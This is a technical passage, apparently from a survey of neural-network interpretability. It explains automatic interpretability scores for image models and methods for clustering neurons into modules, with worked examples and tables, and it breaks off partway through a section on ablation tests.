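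K-means directions also beat single recording sites in the paper's recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, and Klindt and colleagues suggest that brains may use superposition too. The same caution applies here, because if clustering finds more coherent groups of images even in a random network, it may do so in almost any system that responds to images.

They also looked for pairs of neurons that are easier to interpret together than apart. For neurons a and b, they put both sets of activations on the same scale, added them, and calculated

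Synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

Suppose one neuron's top five images are three dogs and two cars, and another's are three dogs and two cats. With label similarity, each neuron's average is 0.4, because four of its ten image pairs have matching labels. If the five images with the highest summed activation are all dogs, the combined average is 1 and the synergy is 0.6. Synergy subtracts the higher of the two individual scores so that two neurons don't score well together just because one of them was already clear.

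Most pairs had negative synergy, meaning that adding a second neuron usually lowered the index, but a sizeable fraction had positive synergy. Pairs with correlated activations had slightly higher synergy. Neurons with a high index gained the least from any partner, which Klindt and colleagues interpret as the partner diluting an already clear neuron. This follows partly from the formula, because a neuron near the maximum has little room to improve. Because 256 neurons form 32,640 pairs, the best few would look impressive even if the pairings were meaningless.

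### The Machine Interpretability Score

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), by members of both research groups, introduced the Machine Interpretability Score, which imitates the human task much more closely. The score is the estimated probability that a person would choose the right image.

Let E+ be the nine strongly exciting example images and E− the nine weakly exciting ones. Let q+ be the new image that excites the unit strongly and q− the one that excites it weakly. The similarity between a new image and a set of examples, s(q, E), is the average of its similarities to the nine images in the set. The first step is to calculate how much closer each new image is to the strong examples than to the weak ones:

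Δ(q) = s(q, E+) − s(q, E−)

The probability of a correct choice is then

p = σ([Δ(q+) − Δ(q−)] / α)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. The score is the average of p over 20 such tasks for the same unit.

Suppose that for channel 17 the strong new image shows a dog and the weak one shows a car. The dog has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.35 to the weak ones, so its Δ is 0.25. The car's averages are 0.35 and 0.45, so its Δ is −0.10. The difference between the two Δ values is 0.35, and with α = 0.16 the probability is σ(0.35/0.16), or 0.90.

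The constant α sets the program's confidence. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel chose its value, 0.16, using 5 per cent of the units with human scores. It must be a divisor because the similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1. Multiplying by 0.16 could never produce a probability above 0.65, and some units score 0.99.

The similarities come from DreamSim, which combines several modern image models and has been tuned to match people's judgements of which images look alike. For single units, the correlation between machine and human scores was 0.80 with DreamSim, 0.70 with an older measure called DISTS and only 0.50 with LPIPS. Random variation in the human scores, with about 30 answers per unit, would limit any measure to an estimated correlation of about 0.82.

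Average scores for whole models correlated with the human averages at 0.98, but this is limited evidence for the scoring method. All three similarity measures did about equally well at this level, and the comparison had only 14 points, several of which came from the same two models on different versions of the task.

A stronger test is to predict how well people will do on units before testing them. The researchers calculated the machine score for every unit in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) and ResNet-50 that people had not yet seen, and picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network. The highest averaged 0.99, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. Then 236 new participants did the image-choice task on these units. They did best on the units with high machine scores, worse on randomly chosen units and worst on those with low scores.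 The correlation between machine scores and human performance was 0.85, though sampling only extreme units raised it. The experiment is good evidence that the machine score can be used to find units people will struggle with.

### What 70 million scores showed

Because the scoring didn't require human participants, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 image models. This took about 1,000 hours on graphics cards. They estimated that human tests would have cost over a billion dollars.

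The average score per model ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. The best units scored about equally well in every model, and most of the difference between models came from the worst units. Some models had a distinct group of units that scored barely above chance. Models that were better at classifying ImageNet photographs tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The human data for nine models had shown no clear relationship between the two for natural images.

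Wider layers scored higher, as expected if more neurons reduce the need for superposition, but width also varies with other things, such as depth. Scores fell over the first fifth of the network's depth, rose steadily after that and fell again in the last tenth.

An untrained ResNet-50 already scored above chance, and its units seemed to depend heavily on colour. After one pass through the training data, its average score jumped to about 0.93, then declined over the remaining 99 passes even as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel suggest that the network first learns simple detectors and later replaces them with more complex ones. An early detector might respond to blue, for example, because blue in an image makes a fish more likely.

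If so, a high score partly reflects how simple a unit's preference is. A blue detector makes the image-choice task easy, but a fin detector with a lower score would be more useful for understanding how a network recognises fish. The score also does not measure recall, because the 20 tasks for each unit use only the 200 images that excite it most and the 200 that excite it least, out of about 1.3 million.

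Sparse autoencoders gave mixed results. In one layer of GoogLeNet, where the neurons already averaged 0.91, autoencoder features showed no strong benefit. In a ResNet-50 layer where the neurons averaged 0.854, the features raised the average to as much as 0.922.

### A shortcut in the task

A person can succeed at the image-choice task without understanding what excites the unit. For example, if all the weakly exciting examples show corn and one of the two new images also shows corn, the person can correctly choose the other by elimination.

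Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how much this matters by replacing the nine strongly exciting examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry little information about what the unit responds to. People were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, rather than the expected 50 per cent.

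In the original experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80, so ResNet-50 seemed slightly easier to interpret. But ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 scored 26 or 27 above its own, which reverses the ranking. Both differences are small, and most differences between models in the original study were not statistically significant. The control experiment is better evidence against ranking models by raw accuracy than it is evidence that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret.

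The Machine Interpretability Score can take the same shortcut, as its formula shows when rearranged:

Δ(q+) − Δ(q−) = [s(q+, E+) − s(q−, E+)] + [s(q−, E−) − s(q+, E−)]

In the dog and car example, the strong examples contribute 0.25 and the weak examples contribute 0.10. If the strong examples became uninformative, their contribution would fall to about zero, but the weak ones would still give a probability of σ(0.10/0.16), or 0.65. A measure that closely matches the human scores therefore also matches whatever people achieved by elimination. The simulated task of Klindt and colleagues avoids this because it uses only the strong examples.

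Colin and colleagues designed two tests in which people can't succeed by ruling out a wrong option. In the first, people saw a feature's top images, with heat maps of where it was active, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. A click scores 50 on a spot with average activation and 100 on the most active spot. In the second, people described the feature in their own words. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well each description fitted the images, with a chance level of 0.19, and a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions were. Both tests used sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers, and the results cover 377 people.

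| Model | Finding the place | Fit of description | Agreement between people | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained with class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained with class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

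The last four are general-purpose models that learn from images alone or from images with captions. All four did worse than ViT-B, the model of similar size trained with labels. Models that performed better on other tasks did not tend to be less interpretable, unlike in the 835-model comparison, although six models are too few to rule out a relationship.

People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, even though that model ranked last for localisation and agreement. Asking people whether they understand a feature is therefore a poor substitute for testing them, and an automatic score that matches their confidence may not measure how well they understand it.

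### Clarity and polysemanticity

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, returned to comparing a unit's top images with each other. "SemanticLens" takes about 30 of them, crops each to the part that matters for the unit, and uses a general-purpose model such as CLIP or DINOv2 to convert each crop into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Crops with similar content should get similar embeddings. A unit's clarity is the average similarity over all pairs:

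clarity = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ cos(v_i, v_j), summed over all i ≠ j

where n is the number of crops and v_i is the embedding of crop i. This is very close to the interpretability index, with more images and a similarity measure that depends more on content than on appearance.

Clarity alone can't distinguish a unit with two clear meanings from one with a single vague meaning. To measure polysemanticity, the researchers divide the embeddings into two clusters, sum each cluster, and subtract the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1.

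For example, suppose a unit's top images are 15 dogs and 15 cars. Any two dogs have a similarity of 0.8, as do any two cars, but a dog and a car have a similarity of 0.2. The unit's clarity is 0.49. A second unit has 30 images of assorted outdoor scenes, and every pair has a similarity of 0.49, so its clarity is also 0.49. Polysemanticity is 0.75 for the first unit and about 0.06 for the second.

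SemanticLens also measures the similarity of two neurons, as the cosine similarity of their average embeddings, and the redundancy of a layer, as the average similarity between each neuron and its closest match. Dreyer and colleagues warn that neurons with similar meanings may still serve different functions. For example, zebra stripes and fish stripes are similar in meaning, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may need to treat their stripes differently.

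More than 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk took part in the studies that tested these measures. For clarity, people chose the clearer of two sets of images and rated how easy it was to see a common theme. For polysemanticity, they said whether a set had one theme, two, three or more, or none. The researchers counted "none" as halfway between one meaning and several, which is slightly odd because people can't interpret such a unit at all. For similarity, people saw three sets of images, two of them from the same neuron, and picked the odd one out. The correlations between the computed measures and people's judgements were above 0.74, and newer versions of CLIP generally matched people's judgements better than older ones.

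These figures come after strict filtering. In the odd-one-out study, the researchers kept 59 of 108 sets of answers. They dropped people who were right less than 55 per cent of the time and people whose confidence didn't fall when they judged the sets being compared to be more alike. Removing careless answers is reasonable, but the correlations therefore describe the more accurate and consistent participants.

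Even after filtering, people found the odd one out in 85.6 per cent of cases, while the program did so in over 97 per cent. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that computed measures may be more reliable than people, though they note that paid workers often hurry. The program is better at telling which images belong to the same neuron, but its extra accuracy is an error when the aim is to measure what people can understand, because it has picked up a difference that people missed.

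The researchers used these measures to compare the second-to-last layers of well-known classifiers. Units in ResNets were clearer than those in vision transformers, and a ResNet-50 trained on a longer schedule had clearer units than the standard one. This seems to contradict the decline in the Machine Interpretability Score during training, but the two results cover different layers. The measures may also favour different units, since embeddings that reflect content may give a high score to a neuron that detects one breed of dog, while a measure of visual similarity would favour one that detects a patch of blue. Penalising activations during training, so that fewer neurons were strongly active at once, generally made units clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant.

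### Newer scores and how far they agree

Most newer scores are variations on clarity. The MonoSemanticity score, from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), is also an average similarity between image embeddings, but it weights some images more than others, so it doesn't need a fixed cut-off such as the top 30. The researchers tested it by showing three people the top 16 images for each of two neurons and asking which set looked more focused on one thing. They then counted how often the chosen neuron also had the higher score. This test can show whether the score ranks neurons as people do, but not how high a neuron must score before people can understand it.

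*DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the meanings of polysemantic neurons, uses both SemanticLens measures, clarity and polysemanticity, with CLIP embeddings. Applied to DINOv2, it ranked first among the compared methods for clarity but second for polysemanticity, so reporting only one measure could change which method appears best.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) looked at agreement between scores more widely. It adapted simulation scoring, OpenAI's method for language models, to images. A captioning model describes each square of a grid laid over an image. A language model receives the captions and activations for five of a feature's top images and generates a name for what they have in common. It then uses that name to predict the activations in five more top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the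 predicted and real activations. The researchers checked this score in a user study.

The new score did not correlate with the MonoSemanticity score or with common technical measures of sparse autoencoders, such as how accurately they rebuild the original activations and how few features they use at a time. These other measures did not correlate with each other either. This is unsurprising for the technical measures, which were not designed to measure what people understand. The mismatch with the MonoSemanticity score is more troubling, because both scores are supposed to measure interpretability and both had been tested on people.

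It is unclear which measure is wrong. Captions lose visual details such as an unusual texture, so simulation could give a low score to a feature whose images plainly look alike. The sample also mixes top and random images, and in language models such mixtures hide overly broad descriptions. The MonoSemanticity score does not test whether anyone could say what the images have in common.

### Can a network's sense of similarity replace people's?

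For the image-choice task with extreme images, scores based on DreamSim have a correlation of 0.80 with the human results, which is almost as high as the noise in the human data allows. But DreamSim's developers tuned it on human judgements, so its measure of similarity doesn't come purely from a network. LPIPS did much worse, but DreamSim also uses newer and larger models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tuning.

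The match between clarity scores and people's judgements is less certain for units with an abstract preference. Dreyer and colleagues expect such units to have low clarity because their images can seem unrelated at first glance. Mu and Andreas's unit for vertical rails is probably an example. A person may notice the rails after looking for long enough, but the average similarity between the images won't reflect them unless the embeddings emphasise vertical lines.

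Results also depend on the model that supplies the embeddings. If it was trained on similar data to the network under test, the two may share biases, and the network's units could score as more coherent than people would judge them to be. Colin and colleagues checked their description scores with six other models and found rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.94 with the original scores, which is reassuring, though some units could still change rank. For a network that detects skin cancer, Dreyer and colleagues switched to a version of CLIP trained on images of skin lesions.

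*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) argues that this dependence adds variation and makes models harder to compare. It proposes the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, which needs neither concept labels nor an outside embedding model. This removes one source of error, but also the part of the calculation with some connection to human perception, so such a score needs checking against human judgments even more than the others do.

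Colin and colleagues provide some evidence on when a network's own measure of similarity helps. Models whose measure matched people's judgments about broad categories, such as animals and vehicles, tended to have more interpretable features, but a match on fine visual detail didn't predict interpretability. The result is tentative because the study covered only six models.

A score that matches human judgements now could also stop matching them if researchers train networks to score well. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel hope for a version of their score that can be used in training, but they warn that networks could then score very well while remaining hard for people to understand. To detect this, researchers would have to repeat the image-choice experiment on the new networks, because the existing human data come from networks that were not trained for the score.

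## Dividing a network into groups of neurons

Klindt and colleagues could try every pair of neurons in a layer of 256, but a layer that size has nearly 280 quadrillion possible groups of ten. To find larger groups, researchers usually treat the network as a graph, a set of points (nodes) connected by links (edges). They can then use algorithms for finding communities in social networks.

### From a network to a graph

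*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats a network as a graph in which every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. Each connection between two neurons is an edge, whose weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight. In a convolutional network, each channel is a node. If a 3-by-3 grid of weights connects a channel to one in the next layer, the weight of the edge between them is the sum of the nine absolute values.

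Absolute values remove the sign of a connection, so strong suppression between two neurons counts the same as equally strong excitation. In a simple layered network, connections run only between neighbouring layers, so two neurons in the same layer never share an edge. They are grouped together only if they connect to similar neurons in the layers above and below.

Edges can also come from activations. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) ranks a set of images by how strongly each excites a neuron, then squares the correlation between two neurons' rankings to get the weight of the edge between them. Correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 both give a weight of 0.64. This graph is much denser than the graph of weights, because any two neurons can share an edge, even within a layer. It also depends on the images used, whereas the graph of weights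 needs no data.

### The normalised cut

A good division keeps heavy edges inside groups and cuts only light ones. But the cheapest cut often just separates one weakly connected neuron from the rest. The normalised cut, or n-cut, discourages this by comparing the edges that leave each group with all the edges its neurons have:

n-cut = Σ W(X_i) / vol(X_i), summed over all groups

W(X_i) is the total weight of the edges that leave group X_i. The group's volume, vol(X_i), is the sum of its neurons' degrees, where a neuron's degree is the total weight of its edges.

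Suppose six neurons form two triangles, ABC and DEF, with one more edge between C and D, and all seven edges have a weight of 1. The neurons in each triangle have degrees of 2, 2 and 3, so each triangle has a volume of 7. Separating the two triangles cuts one edge, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or 0.29. Separating A from the other five neurons would cut two edges and give an n-cut of 2/2 + 2/12, or 1.17.

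The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the probability that a randomly chosen edge leads out of the group it was chosen from. The group is chosen first, with every group equally likely, and then one of its neurons' edges is chosen with probability proportional to its weight. An edge inside the group counts twice, once for each end. For the triangles, the probability is 1/7.

Putting all the neurons in one group would give a perfect n-cut of 0, so researchers have to fix the number of groups beforehand.

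### Spectral clustering

Nobody has a fast way to find the division with the lowest n-cut in a large graph. Filan and colleagues use a standard approximation called spectral clustering, which divides a graph into k groups as follows:

1. Write the edge weights in a matrix A, with a row and a column for each neuron, and write the degrees along the diagonal of a matrix D.
2. Calculate the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A).
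3. Find its k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each is a list with one number per neuron, and neurons with heavy edges between them tend to have similar numbers.
4. Use a neuron's k numbers, one from each eigenvector, as its coordinates.
5. Run K-means on these coordinates, so that neurons close together end up in the same group.

For the two triangles and k = 2, the first eigenvector has the same value for every neuron, so it doesn't help to separate them. The second eigenvector, scaled to a maximum of 1, is 1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1, −1. K-means separates the three positive values from the three negative ones, which recovers the triangles. C and D have the values closest to zero because of the edge between them.

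### How clusterable trained networks are

Filan and colleagues measured a network's clusterability by dividing it into 12 groups and calculating the n-cut. A network could have a low n-cut just because it has a few large weights and many small ones, so they compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. If the original has a lower n-cut than the copies, the difference must be due to how its weights are arranged.

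They trained small fully connected networks, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Some networks trained with dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons at each step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. The researchers also measured the networks before and after pruning, a further stage of training that removes 90 per cent of the connections. These are averages over five networks:

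| Training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.024 | 10.165 | 0.14 |
| With dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 0.33 |
| Standard, then pruning | 8.880 | 9.183 | 0.30 |
| With dropout, then pruning | 8.350 | 9.247 | 0.90 |

In all four conditions, every network had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled copies. Pruning lowered the n-cut of the standard networks by 1.14, but it also lowered that of their shuffled copies by 0.98, so most of its effect came from leaving fewer connections rather than from how they were arranged. Dropout did affect the arrangement, since it widened the gap between the networks and their shuffled copies both before and after pruning.

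None of these networks is close to splitting into separate pieces. Even with an n-cut of 8.35, an edge picked as described above leads out of its group 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 86 per cent before training. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, called trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The result also doesn't hold for every kind of network. After pruning, none of the small convolutional networks beat all of its shuffled copies. A larger one, trained on CIFAR-10, did so reliably only with both dropout and pruning. With pruning alone, its n-cut was 8.13, far worse than the 3.60 of its shuffled copies. Six well-known ImageNet classifiers each beat at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but sometimes by very little. ResNet-50's n-cut, for example, was 4.125, compared with an average of 4.185 for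 its shuffled copies.

Filan and colleagues suspected that networks become clusterable when different parts of a task don't depend on each other. To test this, they trained networks on pairs of narrow digits side by side. The gap after pruning was 0.72 when the correct answer was the last digit of the pair's sum, which required the network to read each half separately, and 0.11 when both halves always showed the same digit.

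In another experiment, they trained networks to memorise random labels for 3,000 images of pure noise, a task with no meaningful parts. These networks were also more clusterable than all their shuffled copies, and the gap of 0.41 was larger than the 0.30 for networks trained on ordinary digits. Networks that failed to learn their random labels had no gap. Clusterability therefore seems to come from learning of any kind, so finding out whether the groups do distinct jobs takes other tests.

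Clusterability is also easy to produce on purpose. Before training, the researchers gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, then strengthened the connections between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. After training and pruning, the n-cut on MNIST was 5.75, compared with 8.88 without this step, and accuracy was almost the same. The method worked much less well in convolutional networks.

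### The modularity score

Newman and Girvan's modularity score, Q, doesn't need a fixed number of groups. It takes the share of edge weight that falls inside groups and subtracts the share one would expect if edges connected neurons at random, with each neuron keeping its degree:

Q = Σ [in(X_i)/m − (vol(X_i)/2m)²], summed over all groups

Here in(X_i) is the weight of the edges inside group X_i, and m is the weight of all the edges in the graph. In the example, six of the seven edges (0.86) lie inside a triangle, and the expected share is (7/14)² + (7/14)², or 0.50. Q is therefore 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36. Putting all six neurons in one group gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the two triangles score higher, and the number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance.

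Modularity and the n-cut are closely related. *Spectral methods for network community detection and graph partitioning* (Newman, 2013) shows that, for two groups, one natural way of approximating the highest modularity leads to the same eigenvector as spectral clustering for the n-cut. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2025) describes an exact link. If we divide each group's contribution to modularity by the group's volume, the grouping with the highest total also has the lowest n-cut. With suitable scaling, the total for k groups is k − 1 minus the n-cut, which is 0.71 for the triangles.

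A positive Q is not enough to show that a network has real groups. Rubinov points out that the formula subtracts only an average and doesn't account for how much random graphs vary around it, and that researchers have found high modularity in graphs that seem to have no modules. Q, like the n-cut, therefore needs a comparison with shuffled networks.

Finding the highest Q is also too hard to do exactly. The popular Louvain algorithm moves one node at a time to whichever group raises Q most, so its result can depend on the order of the moves. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applied it to the attention heads of GPT-2, the components that carry information from one word to another, and found five groups with a Q of 0.283. Over ten runs with different random seeds, Q stayed between 0.264 and 0.285, but the groups changed more. On a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means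 chance agreement, the other nine runs' agreement with the main run averaged 0.84, and the lowest score was 0.67.

Louvain can also wrongly split modules that span several layers of a network. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) found this error with the standard version, while a modified version kept the modules whole.

### Grouping neurons by their causes or their effects

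*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) distinguishes two ways neurons can be similar. Neurons are similar upstream if the same inputs drive them, and similar downstream if they affect the network's output in the same way.

Two neurons can be similar upstream, in when they fire, or downstream, in how they affect the output. In a digit classifier, two neurons that both fire for sevens are similar only upstream if one raises the score for "7" and the other lowers the score for "1". If one neuron fires for sevens with a crossbar and another for sevens without one, they rarely fire together, but they are still similar downstream if both raise the score for "7".

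Lange and colleagues used two measures of each kind. For upstream similarity, they measured how far two neurons' activations vary together across images, and how far the same changes to the pixels affect both neurons. One of the downstream measures is

similarity(i, j) = | average over images of Σ (∂y_o/∂h_i)(∂y_o/∂h_j) |, summed over all outputs o

where ∂y_o/∂h_i is how much output o changes when neuron i's activation rises slightly. If neuron i raises the "7" output by 2 and neuron j raises it by 3, and neither affects any other output, their similarity is 6. The other downstream measure is how much one neuron's effect on the network's error depends on the other neuron's activation. Each of the four measures also had a version that corrects for scale, which made eight in all.

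The researchers trained 249 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. For each layer and each measure, they searched for the groups with the highest modularity. Contrary to their expectations, upstream and downstream measures produced very different groups, although measures of the same kind mostly agreed with each other. The difference was slightly larger in untrained networks, so training doesn't cause it. Recognising digits may not divide naturally into sub-tasks, and the two kinds of group might match better on a task that does.

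Dropout raised modularity more than any other training method Lange and colleagues tried, although they had predicted that it would lower modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed, but the neurons within a group became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could fill in when dropout switched another off. They suggest that this duplication may also explain why dropout made networks more clusterable in the earlier experiments. If so, the large gap of 0.90 may mostly reflect duplication rather than a division of labour.

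### Partitioning neurons and texts together

The methods described so far group neurons but don't show which inputs each group handles. Choosing those inputs by hand would impose the researcher's own categories. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing a language model's neurons and a collection of texts into modules at the same time. Each module consists of a set of neurons and the texts on which those neurons are unusually active.

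They begin with a table that has a row for each neuron and a column for each text. An entry is the average size of the neuron's activation over the text's tokens, rescaled to show how far it is above or below the neuron's usual level. Every neuron and every text must go into exactly one of K modules. The aim is to maximise

L = ξ × B

where ξ, the activation modularity, is the average entry over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module. Despite its name, it has no term for what chance would produce, unlike Q. On its own, ξ can favour one huge module and several tiny ones, so the researchers multiply it by a balance score:

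B = K / Σ [1 / (|U_k| × |S_k|)], summed over all modules

|U_k| and |S_k| are the numbers of neurons and texts in module k. Suppose there are four neurons, four texts and two modules. If each module has two neurons and two texts, B is 2/(1/4 + 1/4), or 4. If one module has three of each and the other has one of each, B is 2/(1/9 + 1), or 1.8. The uneven division would win only if its ξ were more than 2.2 times as high.

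The IterD algorithm starts from a rough division, such as one from K-means. It keeps the texts fixed and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L. It then keeps the neurons fixed and does the same for the texts. It repeats both steps until a full round moves nothing. L never falls, but the search can stop at a division that no single move improves, even if a much better one exists.

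Yu and colleagues tested IterD on three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of language models. They used 1,200 texts from each of seven categories: coding, maths, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. These are the results for the model with 3 billion parameters and ten modules, with L and B in millions:

| Method | L | ξ | B | Accuracy at predicting the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
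| IterD | 20.8 | 0.784 | 26.5 | 74.3% |
| K-means | 12.9 | 0.747 | 17.2 | 69.1% |
| Spectral co-clustering | 12.4 | 0.570 | 21.7 | 64.4% |
| Agglomerative clustering | 7.5 | 0.624 | 12.1 | 72.6% |
| Mini-batch K-means | 7.1 | 0.631 | 11.3 | 69.6% |
| Spectral clustering | 0.6 | 0.219 | 2.6 | 49.1% |

IterD has an L of 20.8, compared with 12.9 for K-means, but L is the quantity that IterD maximises, and the other methods have different aims. Most of the lead comes from balance. IterD's modules are much more even in size than those of K-means (B is 54 per cent higher) but only slightly more active on their own texts (ξ is 5 per cent higher).

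The last column, which Yu and colleagues call informativeness, is a fairer comparison. They reduced each text to ten numbers, the average activation of each module's neurons, and trained a simple classifier to predict the text's category from these numbers. They tested it on 1,400 texts that they had not used to find the modules. Guessing would be right about 14 per cent of the time.

IterD came first again, but only 1.7 points ahead of agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar neurons or groups. This lead alone would be weak evidence, because with 1,400 test texts each accuracy has a sampling error of just over one point. However, IterD also came first for every other model size and number of modules, and it led by 4.2 points with 15 modules in the same model. It seems to find more informative groups than the alternatives, though usually by a modest margin.

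The comparison has no random-group baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 74.3 per cent depends on choosing the groups well. Yu and colleagues also kept only texts that fitted exactly one category, which probably made the categories easier to tell apart. Real requests often mix categories, for example by asking for code that solves a maths problem.

Another language model named each module based on the texts that activated it most strongly. A division into ten modules had one for algorithmic programming, while a division into 20 had separate modules for debugging and for systems programming. In one division into five, the modules were for creative writing, programming problems, text in languages other than English, short direct queries, and prompts that assign the model a role. The last three relate more to how the prompt is written than to the skill it requires.

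### Choices that shape the groups

Whether a network seems clusterable can depend on the number of groups. Filan and colleagues repeated their test on 40 pruned networks, dividing each into different numbers of groups. With four, seven or ten groups, at least 37 of the 40 networks were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies, but with two groups, none were.

Modularity still leaves some of this choice to researchers, because many multiply the expected share by a resolution parameter, γ, which is 1 in the ordinary score. In the example, lowering γ to 0.2 makes a single group of six neurons the best division, while raising it to 3 splits each triangle into a pair and a single neuron. According to *Comparative analysis on the selection of number of clusters in community detection* (2016), minimising the n-cut for two groups is equivalent to maximising modularity at a particular value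 of γ.

Choosing γ automatically is difficult. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) grouped attention heads using 16 values of γ between 0.5 and 2, then kept the division with the highest score. But a higher γ subtracts more from every division's score, so the best possible score always falls as γ rises. The highest score will therefore almost always come from the lowest γ tried, whatever the network is like.

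The type of edge matters too, and each type has a weakness. In a network like the small classifier, one can multiply all of a neuron's incoming weights and its constant by 10, and divide its outgoing weights by 10, without changing the network's output. This changes edges based on weights, and may change the n-cut. Filan and colleagues controlled for this when they trained networks to have a low n-cut, because training could otherwise have lowered the n-cut just by rescaling weights. Edges based on activations don't have this problem, but two components may be correlated just because they receive the same input. Li and colleagues reduced this effect by removing the influence of the shared signal's overall size before calculating correlations.

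In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) use edges that reflect both neurons' activity and their effect on the model's prediction. For each of ten million prompts, they multiplied each neuron's activation in Llama-3.1-8B by the sensitivity of the prediction to that activation, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. Two neurons share an edge if they appear on these lists together far more often than expected from their separate frequencies.

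Forcing every neuron into exactly one group is the most questionable of these choices. Yu and colleagues present their modules as "decoupled", whereas earlier work found heavily overlapping sets of neurons. But the lack of overlap is an assumption of their method, which would produce modules without shared neurons even if most of the model's neurons served several functions. They describe a neuron's module as its primary function and suggest looking for its other functions afterwards. However, a neuron that is equally active for code and translation has no primary function, and the algorithm would still assign it to one module.

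Shilov and colleagues allow overlap by searching for groups at six resolutions and pooling the results, and they don't require every neuron to belong to a group. One of their groups has six neurons, across six layers, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". This looser grouping lowers coverage. With groups of up to 128 neurons, they could account for the contribution of at least one layer in only 10.3 per cent of new prompts.

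## Testing groups for importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues designed a test of whether the neuron groups found by clustering do distinct jobs. They believed it was the first such test to need no human judge. They call a network locally specialised to the extent that distinct groups of its neurons carry out distinct sub-tasks that a person could understand. A program can't directly measure whether a person could understand a sub-task, so they looked for properties that specialised groups should have and that a program can measure.

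### From an ideal network to two scores

They started by imagining a perfectly modular network with three properties:

1. The network needs every sub-task to do well overall.
2. Only one group carries out each sub-task.
3. Each group carries out only one sub-task.

Suppose the small classifier had one group of neurons that detects fur and another that detects wheels. Ablating the fur group would make the classifier worse at recognising dogs and cats, because it needs to detect fur and no other group can. Hod and colleagues call a group important if ablating it reduces performance. Since the fur group only detects fur, its neurons should also tend to respond to images with fur. Hod and colleagues call a group coherent if its neurons are consistently associated with the same features of the input.

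An ideal group would be both important and coherent, but a group can be both without having a function that anyone would recognise. A group with a clear function can also seem unimportant if another group has the same function.

Hod and colleagues illustrate coherence with networks trained to add two digits shown side by side, a task that divides naturally into recognising each digit. To show what each group in the first layer responds to, they correlated every neuron's activation with every pixel. They then averaged these correlation maps over the group, after flipping the sign of some maps so that neurons with exactly opposite responses would not cancel out. Almost all the groups responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups did so less clearly.

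### The four measurements

For larger networks, nobody knows in advance what the groups should be doing. Hod and colleagues therefore applied ablation and feature visualisation, two methods for studying single neurons, to whole groups. Each method gave two measurements.

**Accuracy drop** measures a group's importance. The researchers set all the weights into and out of its neurons to zero and test the network again. If accuracy falls from 90 to 84 per cent, the drop is 6 percentage points.

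**Class range** measures whether the group matters more for some classes than for others. It is the largest drop for any class minus the smallest. If ablating a group causes a 20-point drop on dogs, no drop on cars, and drops in between on the other classes, the range is 20. If every class drops by 6 points, the range is 0. Only the two most extreme classes affect the result, so a group that matters for half the classes can have the same range as a group that matters for one.

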